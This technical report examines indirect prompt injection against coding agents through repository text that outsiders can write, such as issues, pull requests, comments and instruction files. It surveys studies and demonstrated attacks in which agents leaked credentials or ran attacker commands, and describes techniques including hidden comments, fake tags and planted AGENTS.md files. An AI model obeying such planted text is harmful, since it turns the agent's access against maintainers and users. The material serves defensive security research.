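# Repository inputs that outsiders can write and coding agents read

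## How coding agents read a repository

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project and acts on it through tools such as a shell, a file editor or a hosting platform's programming interface. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs, write tests, sort bug reports and review proposed changes. All of these jobs begin with reading, and on a public project almost anyone can add text that an agent might read, for example by filing a bug report. If that text includes instructions, the agent may carry them out, using whatever access the project has given it.

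### Repositories and who can change them

Most software projects use Git, a program that tracks changes in text files, and many use GitHub, a platform that hosts Git projects and adds tools for discussion and review. A repository is the project's folder, which contains all its files, including documentation, and their revision history. A commit is a saved change to one or more files. It records who made the change and when, and usually includes a commit message, a short description written by the author. A branch is a parallel version of the project in the same repository, where people can work without affecting the main version. Checking out a branch loads its version of the files into the working folder.

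Write access lets a person push changes to the repository. Read access only lets a person view and copy it, and GitHub explains in its glossary that every user of the platform has read access to public repositories. A maintainer is a person with write access who decides which changes go in. An outsider is a person without write access, whether or not they have an account.

Outsiders can still contribute to a public repository. Anyone may open an issue, which is a discussion thread for a suggestion, a task or a question. An outsider can also make a fork, which is a copy of the repository under their own account, change it freely, and then open a pull request, which proposes that the original project adopt the changes. A pull request has a title, a description and its own discussion thread. If a maintainer accepts the proposal, they merge it, and the changes become part of the project's own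 branch. Outside code therefore needs a maintainer's approval to enter the project, but an agent can read the issue, the fork and the pull request before a maintainer has decided anything.

### One run of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around it that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a project. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. This includes general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions gathered from several sources, the name of the current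 folder and, last, the user's request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest priority to lowest) that indicates how much weight its content should have.

The model requests a tool call, in this case a shell command that prints README.md. The harness runs the command, appends the request and the printed file to the existing context, which stays unchanged, and sends all of it to the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that happens.

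Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, write the same process as a sequence. At the start of step *t* the model has in front of it

(o_sys, o_user, (r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁))

where o_sys and o_user are the opening instructions and the user's request, and each later triple holds the model's reasoning *r*, its action *a* and the observation *o* that came back. The model generates the next reasoning and action from this entire sequence. An observation is therefore an input to later decisions in the same way as the opening instructions are, at least for as long as it stays in the context.

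Observations also make up most of the sequence, while the user's request is usually only a sentence or two. In preliminary experiments with SWE-agent, an open-source harness, Lindenbauer and colleagues found that observations accounted for about 84% of the tokens (the word fragments a model processes) in an average turn. In *SWE-Pruner*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that each call for a fix, and sorted token use by type of action. Inspecting files and directories took 76.1%, running programs 12.1% and editing 11.8%, over runs that averaged 51 rounds. The two studies count different things, so neither figure corrects the other. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. In real user sessions with systems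 such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tool results took up the largest share of the context and kept growing as the session went on.

Contexts have a maximum length, so harnesses shorten them. SWE-agent replaces older observations with a placeholder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarises the conversation, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that this may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Summarising may also obscure where information came from, since a summary can repeat information from a file without naming the file as its source.

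### Where agents run

Developers use coding agents in four main settings. An agent can run inside a code editor, or in a terminal, where the developer starts it in a project folder and types requests. It can also run as a cloud task on the provider's machine, for example after somebody assigns it an issue. Finally, it can run in an automated workflow, a job that the repository defines and that an event such as a new issue starts. On GitHub, these jobs run on GitHub Actions, and AI companies supply ready-made components for it, such as claude-code-action, codex-action and run-gemini-cli. A maintainer writes the workflow's prompt in advance, so nobody has to be present to type a request.

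Bolin describes a single harness underneath the terminal, cloud and editor versions of Codex, and Anthropic says its agent's loop is the same across the terminal, desktop app, editor extensions, web, Slack and automated pipelines. What an agent reads depends more on its job than on its interface. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) distinguishes agents that triage issues, review pull requests, run inside build-and-test workflows with a shell, or implement changes. Here "coding agent" covers all four, although Nakibly and Babo use the term only for the last group.

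### Four ways text arrives

**Inserted by an event.** When someone opens an issue, GitHub creates a record of the event with fields such as the title and body, and a workflow can copy those fields into a prompt. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example from OpenAI's codex repository. The maintainer's prompt instructs the agent to choose labels for an issue, then has slots for the issue's title and body. GitHub fills the slots before the model runs, so the issue's author has in effect written part of the prompt, and the model cannot avoid reading it.

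Many agents can also fetch issues and comments during a run by connecting to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside services. The text arrives as a tool result when the model calls the tool. The same issue can reach one agent through an event and another through a fetch.

**Coding agents ordinarily read the checked-out files**, which include source code, documentation and configuration in the working folder. The model chooses most of these files, but the harness loads some automatically. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, which holds a project's standing instructions for the agent, or it can read AGENTS.md, a similar file for other coding agents, instead. Claude Code also has access to the current branch and the recent commit history. If somebody has checked out the branch behind an outsider's pull request, the agent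 reads the outsider's version of the project.

Coding agents read the output of programs they run. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, an agent asked to "fix the failing tests" might run the test suite, read the error output, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The first new text the model sees is program output. Tests, build tools and scripts can print text from many places, including the third-party packages they load. They can also assemble messages while running that a reviewer could not have found in any single file beforehand.

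These are only the routes; the inputs that travel along them, and the people who can write each one, make a longer list.

### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model reads during its work, so that the model acts for someone other than its user. An agent asked to label an issue might find an instruction in that issue to do something else, such as print a password it has access to. The attacker only has to write somewhere the agent will later read, and doesn't need access to the agent itself.

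The idea of attacking a model through content it reads goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues instead planted instructions in web pages, emails and other content, and showed that they could steer Bing Chat and test applications that ran on GPT-4. They also hid an instruction in a code comment inside a software package. When a developer opened the package in an editor, the comment could influence GitHub Copilot's suggestions. The attack was "very sensitive to context" and worked much less well inside larger applications. That result is now mostly of historical interest, because the Copilot of 2023 suggested lines of code for a programmer to accept, whereas a coding agent can run commands itself.

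Ordinary code injection looks similar but depends on syntax. A website vulnerable to SQL injection builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into it. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the data and begin a new command, but the database must be able to parse the result. Script injection in GitHub Actions works the same way. If a workflow pastes an issue title into a shell command, a title written in valid shell syntax can run as part of that command.

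Prompt injection, by contrast, relies on semantic influence over the agent and needs no syntactic control over an interpreter, according to Wang, Hou and colleagues. An attacker can write a bug report in plain English or any other language the model handles. The two mechanisms can also occur in one workflow. In the labelling example, a later step passes the agent's answer to a shell script that applies the labels, so an outsider's text can pass through the model and then drive a conventional program.

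David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection can't be fixed the way SQL injection can. The fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so the database can never interpret the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, since internally it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can train models to favour instructions over instruction-like data, or mark the data as data, but David C regards these measures as adding a distinction to a technology that does not have one. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges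 tricks into acting for them. His argument is about what designers can guarantee and does not address how often a particular model will comply. Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks from GitHub against five models and saw clear differences between them. Why models comply at all is a separate question about how developers train and prompt them.

### The trust boundary

In security engineering, a trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives as examples the lines between the public internet and a private network, and between a user's programs and the core of the operating system. Data that crosses a trust boundary may need checking before anything relies on it. For a coding agent, the boundary separates text the agent may follow as instructions from text it should treat only as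 material to work on.

Instructions, specifications and data are hard to separate in a repository because they are all text in one place and the agent reads them with the same tools. Some of that text is supposed to guide the agent. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that naming a tool in a repository's instruction file increases how often agents use it, and that agents used certain tools, including the test runner pytest, almost exclusively where the file mentioned them. Issues are even harder to handle because they exist to request changes, and an agent that disregarded every request in an issue could never fix the bug. A good bug report often lists commands that reproduce the fault, which an agent investigating it has reason to run, but a malicious report can have exactly the same form.

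The wording of a sentence is often not enough to tell whether it is configuration or an attack. Nakibly and Babo point out that a project telling its own triage agent to skip an issue is configuring it, while an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it. The difference is who wrote the text and whose interests it serves, and the agent's context often lacks that information. In Bolin's example, the tool result for README.md contains only a type, an identifier for the call and the printed text. Git records who last changed each line, but a command that simply prints a file omits that record.

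Roles help only partly because they rank whole messages. The labelling workflow puts the maintainer's request and the stranger's issue in the same prompt, so roles cannot rank the request above the issue.

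## Who can write each input, and whose agent reads it

An outsider needs very few rights to write text that a project's agent will read. On GitHub, organisation-owned repositories have five roles, from least access to most: read, triage, write, maintain and admin. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, the read role is enough to open issues, fork the repository, send a pull request from the fork, submit a review, and edit or delete one's own comments. Anyone with an account can do these things on a public project.

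### Rights, routes and removal

Some of what an agent reads comes from outside the repository. A dependency is an outside package that the project's code uses. A submodule is a pointer from the project to a specific commit in another repository. In the table, "read, via a fork" means the author writes the text in their own copy of the repository and then opens a pull request.

| Input | Least right needed to write it | How it reaches the agent | What a person normally sees | Who can remove it |
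|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue title and body | Read | Event or fetch | Title and formatted text | An admin can delete the issue; its author can edit the text |
| Comments | Read | Event or fetch | Formatted text | The author, or anyone with write access |
| Pull request title and body | Read, via a fork | Event or fetch | Title and formatted text | The author can edit it; GitHub's list of roles includes no right to delete a pull request |
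| Review comments | Read | Event or fetch | Formatted text beside the changed lines | The author, or anyone with write access |
| Branch name | Read, via a fork | Event, fetch or Git command | A short label near the pull request's title | The fork's owner |
| Commit message and author | Read, via a fork | Event, fetch or Git command | A name and the message's first line | The fork's owner before merging; afterwards, someone who can rewrite the project's history |
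| Files in a fork | Read | Checkout of the pull request | The changed lines | The fork's owner |
| Instruction files | Write; or read, via a fork | The harness loads them at the start | The changed lines, during review | Anyone with write access to that copy |
| Code comments | Write; or read, via a fork | The agent opens the file | Text among the code | Anyone with write access to that copy |
| README | Write; or read, via a fork | The agent opens the file | A formatted page at the front of the project | Anyone with write access to that copy |
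| Dependencies | The right to publish the package | The agent opens installed files or runs them | A package name and version number | The publisher; a maintainer can drop the package |
| Submodules | Write access to the other repository | Checkout, if it includes submodules | A link to a commit | The other repository's maintainers; this project can drop the link |
| Program output | The right to write any code or data that the program loads | Tool result | A log, often only after a failure | Whoever can change the code or data behind it |

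Adding text often takes fewer rights than removing it. Anyone with read access can open an issue, but only an admin can delete one. Users with the triage role can hide comments, and those with the write role can delete them. Closing an issue leaves its text in place, and Nakibly and Babo found hidden attacks that agents could still read months later in issues that maintainers had closed. An author can also edit a comment after a maintainer has read it, so an agent may later read something different.

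Reviews and commits can look more official than they are. On a project that requires reviews before merging, only approvals from people with write access count. Outsiders can still submit reviews, so an agent that reads the thread may find a confident endorsement from one of them. The author's name on a commit is also weak evidence of who wrote it, because Git copies the name from settings on the committer's computer.

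GitLab, which calls pull requests merge requests, divides the rights somewhat differently. Editing someone else's comment there requires the Maintainer role, which ranks above the Developer role that lets a person push code. The exposure is similar, though. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran prompt injection attacks in live workflows and reproduced two of them on GitLab and Hugging Face as well as GitHub. Both attacks used an instruction file in an unmerged contribution.

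### Author association

GitHub attaches an author association to each issue, pull request and comment, which is a label for how the author relates to the repository. GitHub defines eight values:

- **OWNER:** the repository's owner.
- **MEMBER:** a member of the organisation that owns the repository.
- **COLLABORATOR:** someone with an invitation to collaborate on it.
- **CONTRIBUTOR:** someone who has committed to the repository before.
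- **FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR:** someone who has not committed to this repository before.
- **FIRST_TIMER:** someone who has not committed to anything on GitHub before.
- **MANNEQUIN:** a placeholder for a user whose account nobody has claimed.
- **NONE:** someone with no association with the repository.

A workflow receives the label with the text in the event record and can check it against a list of accepted values before doing anything else. YunoHost, an open-source server project, has a build bot that takes commands from GitHub comments. The bot used to reject anyone who was not a member, owner or collaborator. A one-line change, YunoHost's *Add CONTRIBUTOR to the allowed author_association*, made it accept contributors too, though the code comment above the check still described it as restricted to members and owners. The bot is a conventional program, but a workflow can run the same check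 before starting a coding agent.

The contributor label is hard to use because it covers very different people. By default, GitHub requires approval before a first-time contributor's pull request can start workflows. GitHub warns in its documentation on Actions settings that a malicious user can lose first-time status by getting a maintainer to accept a typo fix, even as part of someone else's pull request. The contributor label also depends on a person's history of accepted commits, so the same fix would undermine both controls.

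The label can also understate someone's position. Nakibly and Babo report that GitHub shows an organisation's member as a contributor if the membership is private. In their study of hidden messages that projects use to coordinate their own agents, they traced 299 messages to accounts that GitHub labelled as contributors but whose commit history showed they were project leads. A workflow that rejects contributors may therefore ignore a project lead, but accepting all contributors may mean following instructions from someone who has only corrected a spelling mistake.

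The lower values have also caused trouble. *First-contribution autolabeler*, a change to a workflow of the code editor Zed, works around a suspected GitHub bug that gives first-time contributors the value NONE. It treats anyone whose value is not on a fixed list as a newcomer, and according to a note in the code, it will break if GitHub adds a new value.

Even a correct author association label describes only the account, so if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments carry the maintainer's label. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledges this limit for the filter that GitHub builds on these labels. Files, packages and program output have no author association. Where the label exists, it may make no difference to the model because, according to GitHub Next, most agents give equal weight to every comment, issue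 body and pull request description.

### Whose agent reads what

Outsiders write issues, which the maintainers' agents read, so a malicious issue threatens the project. Maintainers write the README, which visitors' agents read, for example when a programmer asks an assistant to add a library to their own software. A malicious README therefore threatens the project's users. Nakibly and Babo point out this reversal, in which the maintainers' side is the victim in the first case and the attacker in the second.

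In the first case, the maintainers' agent becomes a confused deputy for the outsider. Isbarov and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot push to the project's main branch, cannot read its secrets and has no administrator account. The attacker can only submit content through public interfaces, such as a pull request from a fork or a comment on an issue. The agent they describe, by contrast, holds a token with write access to the repository, and it can run shell commands on the machine that executes the workflow and post public comments.

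A README attack also uses an agent's privileges, in this case on the visitor's computer, but it requires a maintainer willing to attack the project's own users. This is unusual, though Nakibly and Babo found a README to which the project's lead developer had added a hidden, encoded instruction for language models to buy a digital token.

Contributors' agents read text from a project while preparing changes for it, so the project's owner can also put them at risk. Some projects deliberately include instructions for these agents. The pull request template of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a section in which a person vouches for the testing, and a hidden note tells AI agents not to edit it. One account filed bait issues in its own repositories that told any agent working on them to star all of the account's projects first. The risk therefore depends on who started the agent and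 what access they gave it, as well as on the type of text, such as an issue or a README.

### How text changes status

An outsider's text can become more trusted without changing, usually when it is merged and the outsider's code comments and documentation become part of the project's files. The filter in GitHub's agentic workflows gives its highest trust level to merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them, and ranks them above an owner's unmerged comment.

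GitHub Next's reason is that a maintainer has endorsed merged text. That is a sensible basis for trusting code but a weaker one for trusting instructions. A maintainer reviewing a patch mainly checks whether the code works, and may not consider how an agent would interpret a comment in it. After the merge, an agent that only opens the file sees that comment as part of the project's text.

Templates can obscure authorship twice. A project can keep a template for new issues or pull requests, and GitHub copies its text into each one. If an outsider suggests wording for the template and a maintainer merges it, the wording becomes the project's. GitHub then posts it under the name of everyone who uses the template.

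The second step took Nakibly and Babo a good deal of work. Their classifiers had flagged 13,141 issues, pull requests and comments with hidden text that seemed to address AI agents. In 7,890 of them (60%), all of this text came from the project's own templates, so the apparent author had not written it. Nakibly and Babo found this by comparing each hidden passage with every version of the repository's templates since August 2025, counting close matches as well as exact ones. The comparison missed another 50 items with template text, which reviewers had to trace by hand. A coding agent does not ordinarily make any of these checks in the middle of a task.

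When a bot reposts what someone else wrote, it loses the record of who wrote it. Nakibly and Babo describe a small Discord game whose bot files players' feature requests as GitHub issues, which the owner's coding agent then implements. One player's request included a secret benefit for that player. GitHub lists the account that filed the issue as its author, so the author field doesn't identify the player.

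The same can happen with ordinary maintenance. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, often includes release notes written by a package's publisher in its pull requests. GitHub's filter counts Dependabot as a trusted author, so it treats the publisher's words as trusted too. Better records of what bots do would only partly help. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* defines provenance as metadata that identifies the workflow and run behind an item. A maintainer could use this to find the run that posted a comment, but not who wrote a sentence that the comment quotes.

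### One bug fix, item by item

Suppose a medium-sized Python library has eight maintainers, about two hundred past contributors and forty dependencies. A user reports that its date parser crashes on certain inputs. A maintainer starts a coding agent in a terminal and types "fix issue 412". The agent might read the following.

| What the agent reads, in order | Who could have written it | Does GitHub label the writer? |
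|---|---|---|
| 1. General instructions and list of tools | The harness's developer | No |
| 2. The request to fix issue 412 | The maintainer | No |
| 3. AGENTS.md | Maintainers, and contributors whose edits they merged | No |
| 4. The last ten commit messages | Maintainers, and contributors whose commits they merged | No |
| 5. The issue's title and body | Anyone with an account | Yes |
| 6. An error message that the reporter pasted into the issue | The reporter, or the author of any code or data that produced it | Only the reporter |
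| 7. Six comments on the issue | Anyone with an account | Yes |
| 8. A bot's comment quoting a similar issue | The author of the similar issue | Only the bot |
| 9. The parser's source code and tests | Maintainers and any of the two hundred contributors | No |
| 10. The description of a rejected pull request for the same bug | Anyone with an account | Yes |
| 11. Source code of an installed date-handling package | The package's publisher and contributors | No |
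| 12. Output from the test run | The authors of items 9 and 11, and of every other package the tests load | No |

Only the second item certainly comes from a person with write access to the project. GitHub can supply a label for the account that posted the issue, its comments or the rejected pull request. The agent would have to fetch that label along with the text, and the maintainer would have to decide in advance what the agent should do with each value. For the pasted error message and the bot's comment, the label may describe someone other than the person who wrote the text.

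If the maintainer excludes everything an outsider might have written, the agent loses the pasted error that shows where to look and the test output that shows whether the fix worked.

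## Issue, pull request and comment text

When an outsider's issue triggers a workflow, GitHub runs it on a temporary machine called a runner. The workflow file can refer to parts of the event by name, such as `github.event.issue.title`, and GitHub replaces each name with the outsider's text before the step runs. This text can go into a shell command or a prompt. In a prompt, it can influence the model's next tool call before anyone on the project has read the issue.

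### Why the shell fix does not work for prompts

The shell version of this problem is older than coding agents. GitHub Security Lab, the platform's security research team, published guidance on untrusted input to workflows in 2021. The flaw arises because GitHub fills in the event fields before the shell reads the script, so the shell receives a finished command with no record of which characters the maintainer wrote. Quotation marks around the field don't help on their own, because an outsider's text can contain a closing quotation mark.

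The usual fix is to put the text in an environment variable, a named value that the runner stores outside the script. The script refers to the variable by name, inside quotation marks. The shell parses the command before inserting the value as a single piece of text, so it doesn't run any shell syntax in an issue title.

Storing issue text in environment variables protects a shell but not a prompt. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, 2025) examined the workflow that sorted new issues in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The workflow stored each issue's title and body in environment variables, then inserted their values into the prompt, so the model read the same words it would have read without the variables. Quotation marks around the issue text are also weaker in a prompt, because a shell applies a fixed rule to them, while a model only tends to treat quoted text as a quotation.

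### Prompt-to-agent and prompt-to-script

Wang and colleagues, who described the issue-labelling workflow in OpenAI's codex repository, call the general flaw agentic workflow injection. It occurs when untrusted event text enters an agent's prompt or other input and then influences the agent or later workflow steps, which run with the workflow's authority. They assume an attacker with roughly an outsider's rights.

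Injection through issue, pull request and comment text can follow two patterns. In prompt-to-agent injection, the outsider's text reaches a model that has tools, and the model misuses them. In prompt-to-script injection, the text influences the model's answer, and an ordinary script later acts on that answer, so this can happen even if the model has no tools.

In Wang and colleagues' simplified version, the codex labelling workflow has two jobs, the first of which starts whenever someone opens an issue. A wildcard in one setting lets any GitHub user start the agent. The prompt includes an instruction to return the labels in JSON, a standard text format for structured data.

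In the prompt-to-agent path, GitHub copies the issue's body into the prompt. The body might contain a normal crash report followed by a paragraph addressed to the agent. If the model takes that paragraph as an instruction, it can act on it with any tools the workflow allows.

In the prompt-to-script path, the first job saves the agent's final message and passes it to the second job, where a shell script extracts each label and runs a GitHub command to add it to the issue. The script can't check whether the agent chose a label because of the crash or because of the extra paragraph.

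An attacker would gain little from the script in this workflow, because it takes the issue number from the event instead of the model and handles each label as text. The likely result is a wrong label on the attacker's own issue. Other workflows rely more on the model's answer. An example workflow that Google published for run-gemini-cli collected several issues and asked Gemini to return issue numbers along with labels. A later script checked that the labels were valid, but not that the numbers belonged to issues in the batch, so text in one issue could change the labels on a different issue or on a pull request.

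GitHub's own starter template for summarising new issues was more dangerous. It pasted the model's summary into a shell command between single quotation marks. If an attacker got the model to include a single quotation mark in its summary, the shell could run the rest as commands, in a step that had a token with write access to issues. GitHub Security Lab warned about the same flaw in 2021, but here the attacker's text passes through a model before reaching the shell.

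### How common the flaw is

Wang and colleagues first looked at actions, the reusable components from which people build workflows. They examined 1,033 actions that GitHub's marketplace listed as AI-assisted or that they found by searching. A language model extracted each action's properties from its files and documentation, and it agreed with human reviewers on 95.9% of the fields in a sample of 100 records. Only 21 of the actions had a setting to control who could start them. Although 301 of the actions turned out not to use a language model, 21 is still under 3% of the remaining 732.

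They then built TaintAWI, a program that reads workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, which marks data an attacker can control as tainted and follows it to see where it ends up. The rules are roughly these:

1. An event field that an outsider can write is tainted.
2. Anything that receives tainted data is also tainted.
3. If tainted data reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, the program reports a prompt-to-agent flaw.
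4. If tainted data reaches the prompt of any AI action, everything that action outputs becomes tainted.
5. If tainted output reaches a sensitive operation, such as a command that edits issues or pushes code, the program reports a prompt-to-script flaw.

The program then discards paths that outsiders cannot use, for example because the workflow checks the author association or the action accepts only people with write access. It doesn't count a wildcard as a check. It also doesn't count a prompt sentence telling the model to ignore injected instructions, because the model reads that sentence the same way it reads the attack.

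The fourth rule assumes that an attacker might control any answer a model gives to a tainted prompt. Conventional taint analysis follows data as a program copies it, but an issue can influence a model's answer even when the answer repeats none of the issue's words. When Wang and colleagues turned this rule off, TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 cases they eventually confirmed.

The researchers ran the program on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. In 881 workflows, it found a path from an outsider's text to an agent or a sensitive operation. Effective checks blocked 362 of these, leaving 519 reports. The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand and confirmed that 496 were exploitable, about 3.7% of the workflows tested. Nobody had previously reported 343 of them.

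"Confirmed exploitable" means that the reviewers judged that an outsider could reach the vulnerable part of each of the 496 workflows under the study's assumptions, one of which is that text in a prompt can steer the model. They describe no live attacks on these workflows and did not measure how often a model would comply. They also acknowledge that missing secrets, failed runs or a project's own policies could stop an attack in practice.

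Issue titles or bodies were a source in 429 of the confirmed cases, pull request titles or bodies in 50, comments or reviews in 24, and branch names and commit data in 18. Some cases had more than one source.

Most of the cases did not involve a coding agent. GitHub's ai-inference action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, accounted for 393 of them. The most widely used coding agent action accounted for very few:

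| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Setting to control who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | Yes |
| ai-inference | 795 | 393 | No |
| codex-action | 492 | 14 | Yes |
| run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | No |
| claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | No |

The defaults probably explain much of this difference. According to Daelman, the Claude Code and Codex actions don't run for users without write access unless a maintainer changes a setting. One mistake by GitHub also accounts for many of the ai-inference cases, because 93 of the 519 reports came from workflows that copied the old version of its summary template.

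The cases also vary in severity. In 391 of them, an attacker could make changes through GitHub, such as adding labels or posting comments. In 307, an attacker could reach a shell or another tool. A maintainer can undo wrong labels, but control of a shell could expose the workflow's credentials.

### Demonstrated attacks on automated workflows

Several security researchers have tested real agents. Daelman, who works for the security company Aikido, copied Gemini CLI's issue workflow to a private repository and gave it test credentials. The agent could run only four shell commands, one to print text and three to view, edit or comment on issues. It also had a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token with write access to issues and pull requests.

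Daelman submitted an issue that added instructions to an ordinary complaint about a login button. The agent edited the issue to include the credentials, which anyone could have read on a public project. Limiting the agent to a short list of commands did not prevent the leak because editing a public issue can publish information. Daelman reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies used the same pattern, but does not name them and says that only some of the affected workflows had a confirmed route for an attack.

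In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published a set of attacks called Comment and Control, two of them developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. They are called that because the attacker both sends instructions and collects the results through GitHub, and needs no server. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of Guan's account, covers three agents.

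The first was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that looks for security problems in pull requests. It inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt, did not restrict the agent's tools, and let the agent inherit all of the workflow's environment variables. A malicious title made Claude run commands and report the project's credentials as a "security finding" in a comment on the pull request.

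By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows started by a pull request from a fork. An outsider could therefore carry out this attack only against projects that used the action in a workflow that makes secrets available anyway, for example through `pull_request_target`, a trigger that runs workflows with the main repository's privileges. Guan says that such repositories exist but doesn't estimate how many.

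The second target was Google's Gemini CLI action. Guan's group used an issue title and a series of comments to get the agent to post its full API key publicly. Issues don't come from forks, so the default protection for forks doesn't apply to them. The third target, GitHub's Copilot coding agent, requires a maintainer's involvement.

Other researchers found further problems in Anthropic's main GitHub action. Microsoft (2026) reported that the action could expose a workflow's secrets while processing untrusted GitHub content. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* describes an attack by RyotaK of the security company GMO Flatt Security, in which a bot account opened an issue that looked like an error message. The agent followed the instructions in the issue and wrote its environment variables back into it. An attacker could exchange those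 values for a token with full write access to the repository. Anthropic's repository for the action ran the same workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that depend on it.

Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, Novee tested each agent in the vendor's own repositories. With Claude Code, an issue led to code running on the runner, where it could read files and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. The harness had pre-approved certain Git commands and checked them for dangerous shell syntax, but a command that passed the check could still make Git start another program. After Anthropic removed that route, Meged found others. SC Media reports that one leaked data by encoding it in requests to a repository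 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

The attack on Codex used a workflow that looked for duplicate issues. OpenAI had split the work into two runs of the agent. The first read the outsider's issue, and the second applied a label using a GitHub token. A conventional program checked the first run's answer before the second could start. But both runs shared a working folder, and an attacker could write an issue that led the first agent to create an AGENTS.md file there. The harness then loaded this file as guidance for the second agent, which had the token. The check did not prevent this because it covered only the answer, and the attacker's instructions were in the file. The attack also let an outsider supply an instruction file by opening an issue, instead of having to submit the file in a pull request.

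eSecurity Planet reports that other organisations could be exposed in the same way because the vendors shipped similar default configurations. This is hard to square with Daelman's finding that two of the three actions turn away users without write access by default. Exposure probably depends on whether a project has opened its workflow to outsiders, as a project that wants automatic issue sorting has good reason to do.

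One of the Gemini CLI flaws, CVE-2026-12537, involved a crafted configuration file instead of issue text. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* found no confirmed widespread exploitation when the Black Hat research came out. However, issue text has played a part in at least one real compromise, that of the coding agent Cline.

### When a maintainer hands over the issue

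In the previous cases, an event started the agent. A maintainer can also start it by reading an issue, deciding that it is reasonable and assigning it to the agent. This adds a human check, but the check only covers what the maintainer can see.

Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, published in August 2025, demonstrated prompt injection through a GitHub issue, using Copilot's coding agent and a small web application that the security company had built for the test. The visible text of the issue was a request for Spanish and French translations. The issue also contained instructions, hidden in GitHub's normal display, for Copilot to use a particular translation package and run a script while installing it.

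The script changed a download address in the project's lock file, a long, automatically generated list of the exact packages the project uses. The application would then install an altered package that let the attacker run commands on its server. Copilot opened a pull request that appeared only to add the translations. The maintainer could have caught the change during review, but Trail of Bits chose the lock file because programmers rarely check changes to it.

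Copilot's harness put the issue's title and description between tags to separate them from its other instructions. The tags were text, so an outsider could imitate them. Trail of Bits put its own tags in the issue, along with an invented conversation in which the user made further requests and the assistant agreed to them. Trail of Bits demonstrated one successful attack on a repository it controlled and did not report a success rate over repeated attempts.

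Guan's attack on Copilot also began with an assigned issue and hid the instructions in an HTML comment. The aim was to steal credentials. To prevent such theft, GitHub removed sensitive variables from the agent's shell, scanned the agent's commits for secrets and limited the sites the agent could contact. But other processes on the same machine still held the credentials, the agent saved them in a form the scan did not recognise, and GitHub was a permitted site. Copilot committed the credentials to its own pull request, where the attacker could collect them.

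RoguePilot, which Orca Security disclosed in February 2026, affected Codespaces, GitHub's cloud-based development environments. When someone opened a codespace from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's description as a prompt, so hidden instructions in the description could make it leak the repository's access token. The maintainer only had to open the codespace, without asking Copilot to do anything.

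### What vendors have fixed

| Affected system | Reported in or by | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Codex issue labeller | Wang and colleagues | OpenAI acknowledged the report |
| Google's example for sorting issues | Wang and colleagues | Google changed the workflow and its security guidance |
| GitHub's summary template | Wang and colleagues | GitHub moved the model's answer into an environment variable in February 2026 |
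| Gemini CLI's own issue workflow | Daelman | Google fixed it within four days |
| Claude Code Security Review | ThreatCluster | Anthropic rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and added warnings to its documentation |
| Gemini CLI action (Comment and Control) | SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* | Google added protective instructions to the system prompt |
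| Copilot's exposed credentials | ThreatCluster | GitHub called it a known architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |
| Copilot in Codespaces (RoguePilot) | Orca Security | Microsoft patched it |
| Claude Code's action (issue from a bot) | The Next Web | Anthropic patched it within four days |
| Claude Code (Black Hat research) | eSecurity Planet | Anthropic issued several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316 |
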